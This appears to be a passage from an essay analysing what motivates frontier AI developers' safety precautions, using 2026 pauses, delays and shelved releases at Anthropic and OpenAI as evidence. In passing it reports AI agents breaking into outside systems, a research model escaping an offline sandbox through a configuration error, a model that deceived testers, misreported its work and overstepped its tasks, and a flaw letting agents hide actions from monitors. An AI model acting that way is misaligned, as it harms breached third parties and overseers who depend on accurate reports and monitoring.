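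It does show that an unconditional promise means little when the company that made it can rewrite it. The replacement promise may also rarely apply, because Amodei says that American frontier developers are usually within a few months of each other, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

Anthropic kept the promise for more than a year after Trump revoked the Biden order, so the timing does not fit a simple response to the federal retreat. In May 2025, it even applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to a new model before it was sure the model needed them.

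### What Anthropic would do alone

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He reached this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that many agents could work together on harmful goals nobody had given them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

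The essay proposed three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

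Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. Amodei said the second required coordination across the industry, some of which would need government support for legal reasons. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

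Outside evaluators make conditional promises more useful, because companies are more likely to slow down if they can check that their rivals have done the same. But evaluators have had less access than planned. Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on Anthropic in November, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

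On 30 November, Amodei announced further steps that did not depend on rivals. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect its weights. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead.

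Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. We would expect such precautions from a founder who fears the harm itself, since customers would not normally notice them.

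The evidence would be stronger if someone outside Anthropic had confirmed it. Tech Trenches complains that the company is the only source for both the original training date and the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its registration statement, where a false claim could lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic probably did postpone the training, though outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much would have happened anyway.

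Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would use the model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which gives a rough measure of how much of its effort depends on other developers doing the same.

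The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it can improve itself without people. Six waits would add only 84 days. The first wait would still give researchers two weeks to examine a new model before it helped design the next, but it is hardly a sacrifice that shows commitment to safety if researchers can use an older model in the meantime.

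Some of the other precautions probably required greater sacrifices. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. The blog notes that Anthropic still released products through the autumn, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

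### Who controls the decision

A founder's beliefs matter only if the founder can act on them. At most public companies, shareholders who dislike an expensive delay can elect directors who will end it. Anthropic's structure makes this much harder. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single Class F share, and that percentage will stay the same however many new shares Anthropic issues.

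The Class F share has no right to profits and no vote on the directors elected by the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trust's members have no financial interest in the company and should be experts in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust could therefore restrain the founders if they put profit ahead of safety, until the founders and employees voted together to overrule it.

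Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the trust may stop the founders from enriching themselves unfairly but be less willing to stop a dangerous training run. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but he was reinstated within a week.

A founder's beliefs matter more when the founder controls the company, whatever those beliefs are. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which has had poor safety grades, and xAI did not get good grades under Musk's control either. The Class F share protects Anthropic's founders whether they decide to slow down or speed up.

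The registration statement also shows strong pressure to speed up. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and, according to Mowshowitz, that it would lose to them if it could not use AI to build better AI. David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that AI's abilities might outpace its safety. The founders can outvote shareholders, but they still need money to pay for computing power.

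### When safety is also the brand

The main reason to doubt Anthropic's sincerity is that caution is part of its brand. Boston 25 News reports that the founders' letter to prospective shareholders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization". A delay that attracts admiring headlines may bring in customers, recruits and investors. In the formula for costly signals, the brand raises *g*, so a precaution that looks expensive may be profitable. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay.

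That rise is weak evidence about the delay. Tech Trenches, although sceptical of Anthropic, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

Amodei's concern about AI risk came before Anthropic's brand. He worked on the subject in 2016, five years before he helped found the company, when there were few customers to impress. The brand also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, since doing so damaged its reputation for caution. Competition, or a belief that a unilateral pause would do no good, explains that decision better.

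Founders who care about safety may build a reputation for it, and they then have more to lose from carelessness, even if their beliefs weaken. The gain to Anthropic's brand was probably small for a decision like the data retention rule, which it expected to be unpopular with customers, but could easily have exceeded the cost of the 14-day wait.

Even a sincere founder may be the wrong person to decide how fast to go, because he may be too confident that his own company can handle the danger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei agrees at least that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

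## Telling the motives apart when several act at once

When Anthropic postpones a training run, its founders may be acting on their fears about AI, but the delay also suits its brand and pleases many of its researchers. Outsiders can tell these motives apart only where they lead to different actions.

| Motive | Precautions it favours | When effort changes | Harms it covers best | Companies that should do most | If competition sharpens |
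|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory threat | Ones legislators can see | When binding rules look more or less likely | Whatever legislators are debating | Those with most to lose from new rules | Weakens, unless the rules would bind rivals too |
| Reputation | Published ones, and ones that prevent embarrassing failures | After publicity | Failures that are easy to understand and to blame on one company | Well-known ones, especially if known for caution | Weakens if users have no safer product to switch to |
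| Liability | Ones a court could examine, perhaps with fewer written records | After lawsuits and rulings | Moderate harm with a known victim and a provable cause | Those with enough money to lose | Weakens if lower standards become normal practice |
| Business customers | Ones that questionnaires and contracts cover | At sale and renewal | Errors, data leaks and manipulation | Those that depend on business revenue | Depends on whether rivals offer more safety or more convenience |
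| Employees | Ones staff can see, including some the public cannot | After resignations and protests | Whatever researchers fear | Those that recruit on their mission | Weakens if no other employer is more careful |
| Founders' beliefs | Public and hidden ones alike | When founders change their view of the danger | Catastrophe | Those whose founders are worried and in control | Founders do less alone but favour rules for everyone |

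Hidden precautions against catastrophe are the best evidence for telling the motives apart, because worried founders and employees have much more reason to want them than anyone else does. Outsiders also know the least about these precautions. Published safety frameworks are easy to find, but they are weaker evidence because almost every motive in the table gives a developer some reason to publish one.

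### How much a piece of evidence should count

Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to act mainly on its founders' beliefs or mainly to protect its reputation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far a new piece of evidence should move those odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under belief ÷ chance of it under reputation)

The chances in the next table are invented.

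| What the observer learns | Chance under belief | Chance under reputation | New odds, belief to reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer published a system card | 80% | 80% | 1 to 1 |
| It spent money on security without announcing it | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| It announced such spending itself | 18% | 18% | 1 to 1 |

Developers usually publish system cards whether or not belief is their main motive, so seeing one doesn't help identify the motive. The unannounced spending is three times as likely if belief is the main motive, so learning of it raises the probability that it is from 50% to 75%.

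The last row assumes that a developer driven by belief spends the money 60% of the time but announces it in only 30% of those cases, while one driven by reputation spends it 20% of the time and announces it in 90% of those cases. Both therefore have an 18% chance of spending the money and announcing it, even though the first is three times as likely to spend it. Real companies won't match these figures exactly, but most of what the public knows about hidden precautions comes from the companies that took them.

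Hearing of no unannounced spending is also weak evidence about motive. If outsiders learn of a quarter of all unannounced spending, they hear about it 15% of the time when belief is the dominant motive and 5% when reputation is. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability that belief dominates from 50% to only about 47%.

Adding up many small signs can also mislead. Three independent signs, each favouring belief as the motive by 3 to 1, would turn even odds into 27 to 1. But a larger safety team, a bigger security budget and a late launch may all result from a single meeting after a bad week, and an observer who then counts them separately will be far too confident.

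### What developers did after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents at several developers got into other organisations' computer systems during testing or training. These incidents strengthened almost every motive for investing in safety at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a company is acting on. They made headlines, exposed the companies to possible lawsuits, alarmed the companies' own researchers, and gave politicians a reason to act.

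OpenAI's response is the best documented, though most of the documentation comes from OpenAI itself. Its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets a Critical threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

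OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

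| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks |
| July | OpenAI | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slowed Astra's development |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Disclosed the two-week training pause |
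| 31 August | Anthropic | Disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Mid-September | Meta | Said it had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused frontier training, which resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |

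Stopping the research runs in July is weak evidence of any particular motive, because any company that finds its software attacking strangers will try to stop it, if only to limit the damages it might owe.

The pause disclosed on 20 July is more informative. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited use by its own staff revealed kinds of failures that pre-release tests had missed. Customers did not have this model, so their complaints could not have caused the pause. Fear of the harm would probably lead a company to pause, and so would pressure from employees who saw the failures. But a company also has a commercial reason to fix a product before selling it, and the public knows about the pause because OpenAI chose to describe it.

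### Reading the August pause

By OpenAI's account, the August measures were expensive. The company wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. At that rate, OpenAI would spend about $20 million more to watch for misconduct for every $100 million of monitored computing. That spending continues after press coverage ends, and customers never see most of the training being monitored.

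This makes the monitoring better evidence of concern about the harm than the announcement of a pause is. It is still not conclusive, because a second attack would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, and after the first one OpenAI could hardly have argued in court that the danger was unforeseeable.

Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer-facing products continued during the pause. OpenAI unveiled Astra in September, within two months of slowing it, but with tighter restrictions on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A company trying to protect its revenue would have kept working on products, but a company worried about safety might have too, because the recent failures had occurred in research environments.

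The pause may have ended before the public heard about it. OpenAI's post describes it in the past tense, though some outlets, including the technology site tbreak, reported that it was just beginning. If OpenAI paused first and told the public later, publicity was probably not its only reason. But a company that paused for publicity could also have waited a fortnight to announce it.

Employees may also have mattered. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams. This sequence fits the prediction that companies make concessions after resignations. However, Axios does not say why these people left,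 and Freedman was judging the company from outside.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Dan Shipper as saying that researchers were worried because the problem was apparently older and more widespread than they had first thought. Researchers who learn that their safeguards have failed may change their managers' minds as well as threaten to leave. In the table, the same conversation would count as employee pressure if management listened for fear of losing the researchers, or as a change in founders' beliefs if management was persuaded.

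### Anthropic, Meta and the comparison between companies

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. It also contradicts a simple reading of the belief explanation, which would predict that Anthropic would pause first and for longer because it had the better safety grades.

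Differences between the incidents may explain part of this. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment, whereas Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. A company whose barriers failed has more to fix than one that granted access by mistake, so Anthropic could have been just as worried and still seen less need for a pause.

Anthropic's disclosure of 31 August also complicates the comparison. It is compatible with the company's earlier statement, because pausing certain training environments is narrower than pausing a company's most capable models. If Anthropic had already stopped that training in mid-August, it was taking a precaution while telling the public that it did not need a larger one. Concern for reputation is a poor explanation for this, because a company seeking credit would have mentioned the smaller pause.

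Halting the outside evaluations is harder to classify as safety effort, because it removed the setting in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems but also interrupted tests meant to reveal what those models could do. Fear of liability would explain the halt well, since another break-in would have added another possible plaintiff, but so would almost any ordinary concern for the people affected.

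Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, which is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes. The two rivals could have adopted the same precaution out of shared fear, out of shared embarrassment, or because neither wanted a court to find that it had fallen below a new standard.

Of the three companies' actions, Meta's delay is the weakest evidence. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company hoping to avoid new rules would say the same, because a voluntary delay makes a law look less necessary. Meta may also have delayed the model for good reasons, but even a short delay could protect its reputation or help it avoid regulation, and Zuckerberg's statement does little to rule out those motives.

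### The model that OpenAI did not release

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a large sacrifice for OpenAI. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, who it hoped would build on its new models.

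OpenAI's customers would share its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. A bank would not want such an agent near its payments system, and lawyers would not want to defend the agent's behavior in a liability case.

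The decision is consistent with sincere fear, but pressure from business customers and concern about liability could explain it almost as well. A better test would be whether the company shelved a model that served customers perfectly but endangered everyone else, because it would lose sales and avoid few complaints by doing so.

OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 family the week before and promised more soon. In the earlier formula for costly signals, *c* is the profit from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra minus the profit from selling customers something else. If most customers kept using GPT-6 Astra, *c* could have been modest.

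The motives are easier to tell apart in the training pause that began on 20 September. OpenAI had already replaced live internet access with an offline copy of the web for its frontier models in training, but a research model exploited a configuration error to get outside it. According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company paused frontier training for 11 days and set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws.

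Sales are a poor explanation for the pause, because no customer was waiting for an explanation of this research model's conduct. OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation, since another attack from its systems would have been humiliating. But the company seems to have used the time to work on containment, which someone worried about losing control of a model would want done even if no one outside were watching.

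Outsiders can check some of that work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

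OpenAI has kept up the policy, at least in its public statements. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that new safety requirements were slowing its releases and that it would train frontier models without live internet access. Because two months had passed since the shelved release, a purely short-term concern for headlines is a somewhat less likely motive. Keeping the requirements when a rival has a better model would be a harder test, and there has been little time for that to happen.

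### Regulation had not gone away

President Trump rejected new guardrails for AI in September, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. The same month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI slowed Astra and disclosed its training pause in August, before Hawley's inquiry and Trump's remarks, so neither event caused those decisions. But Axios reported that the commission's investigation had begun earlier, and a company whose agents have attacked another business has reason to expect one even without a senator's inquiry. OpenAI's September pause and the shelved release came after Hawley acted, so political pressure is a more plausible explanation for them.

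The two investigations involve slightly different motives. The Federal Trade Commission enforces existing consumer law, so fear of its investigation is close to fear of a lawsuit. A Senate inquiry can lead to new legislation, so it adds more directly to the threat of regulation. But a company's lawyers would probably prepare for both by collecting the same documents and fixing the same faults.

The White House also had some involvement. Developers faced a voluntary federal review before releasing models, and an official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that the administration was still working out its rules for such reviews. A cautious company may hope to influence the rules while they are unsettled, even under a president who dislikes regulation.

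European and state rules also make motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets legal requirements such as those of the EU's AI Act, says that the Preparedness Framework may go beyond current law. OpenAI slowed Astra under the Preparedness Framework, so its stated reason was its own policy. But the company may also have wanted to show European regulators that companies follow such policies.

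In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for signs of serious incidents. The threat of regulation doesn't easily explain why a company would ask for a rule, unless it expects one anyway and wants the rule to match what it already does. OpenAI had just paid for such monitoring, so the requirement would have cost it little and its rivals more. A founder who feared careless rivals would also have wanted this requirement.

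### Do companies keep promises when nobody checks?

The best evidence on what regulatory scrutiny adds to the other motives comes from research on air pollution. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They compared facilities that had promised to regulate themselves to find out under what conditions the promise led to better compliance.

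Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of what is right but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

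The result about threats does not fit well with the simplest version of the regulatory-threat explanation. A company pressured into making a promise may do only enough to get the regulator to leave it alone. A company that volunteers may already have wanted to improve, which would explain some of the pattern even if the threat itself had no effect. According to Ruvinsky, who summarised the study for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, sanctions still matter, but regulators' attention does more than their threats to make companies follow through.

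For AI, this suggests separating the effect of possible new rules from the effect of routine inspection. Revoking the Biden order ended its reporting requirement, which removed both a form of surveillance and a sign that stricter rules might follow. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that developers could continue making safety promises for other reasons but become less likely to keep them.

The comparison has serious limits. A facility under the Clean Air Act already had legal duties, and an inspector could often tell whether it had violated them. Much of frontier AI safety has no agreed measure, and a developer can change its own safety framework before violating it. The regulators in the study could also punish violations, so being watched carried an implied threat even when nobody made an explicit one. Observation by people who can't punish violations might have much less effect.

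Outside evaluators now observe some of what AI companies do, but only when the company lets them in. Short told Ruvinsky that activists can also act as "another source of surveillance", but an AI developer's training runs happen on its own computers, where activists can't watch them as they would a factory's chimney from a public road. Short and Toffel's finding about competitors also matters here, because an evaluator inside Anthropic cannot reassure it that xAI is being equally careful.

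In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the release but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection would hold even if OpenAI's motives were entirely sincere, because the next decision might fall to a company with worse motives.

### How the motives depend on one another

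Several motives can together lead a company to take a precaution even if no single one is necessary. Suppose a pause costs a developer $70 million. The founders value the added safety at $50 million, and the pause also brings $40 million in reputation and $40 million from keeping researchers who would otherwise leave. If any one of these benefits disappeared, the other two would still be worth at least $80 million and the pause would go ahead, but it would not if two disappeared. No single motive therefore explains the pause, and a company could lose one of its reasons for caution without visibly changing its conduct.

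Some motives also strengthen others. Courts judge reasonable care partly by industry practice, so precautions that developers adopted for other reasons can strengthen the pressure from liability. If developers instead remove commitments from their frameworks because the regulatory threat has faded, the standard that plaintiffs can point to will gradually weaken. The federal retreat could therefore eventually reduce liability, even if no court or legislature changes the law.

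Publicity makes employee pressure and concern for reputation strengthen each other. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a serious safety lapse by ten percentage points, and the lapse would cost the company $1 billion if the public learned of it. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the precaution saves an expected $20 million in reputational damage. If employees can speak freely and that chance rises to 60%, it saves $60 million. A strict confidentiality agreement would therefore weaken the reputational motive as well as employees' own power to protest. The threat of resignation also matters more when journalists report who has left and customers read about it.

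A serious incident could bring the industry-wide backlash that Anthropic warned investors about. It could also reduce the company's sales, since Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, as Boston 25 News notes. Preventing such an incident protects the company's reputation and sales and makes new rules less likely, so its managers may never need to decide which of these benefits justifies the spending.

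Sincere concern about safety can also lead a developer to move faster. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other dangerous AI. Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A sincere researcher could accept his argument and conclude that a pause would be dangerous, so speed is poor evidence that a developer does not care about safety.

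Investors can also disagree about caution. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to a report in The Information cited by Axios, while another defended his warnings as credible. A reputation for caution can help a company raise money, but investors still expect a return, which can push the company to keep up with rivals.

Only competition can weaken every motive in the table. It makes each week of testing more expensive, and it can leave users with no safer product to switch to and researchers with no better employer to move to. In the earlier model, the five motives other than regulatory threat added up to 8, so effort was 8 when *k* = 1. If competition raises *k* to 1.5, effort falls to about 5.3. If it also halves the five motives, effort falls to about 2.7, a third of the original level.

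Halving is an assumption, and competition may work differently. A rival with a safer product can lead business customers to demand more safety, and a rival with a better safety reputation can recruit a careless company's researchers. Freedman told Axios that how long the companies' efforts last and how robust they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. These two factors are connected, because a developer that cannot tell whether its model is safe will more easily believe it is ready when a competitor is about to launch.
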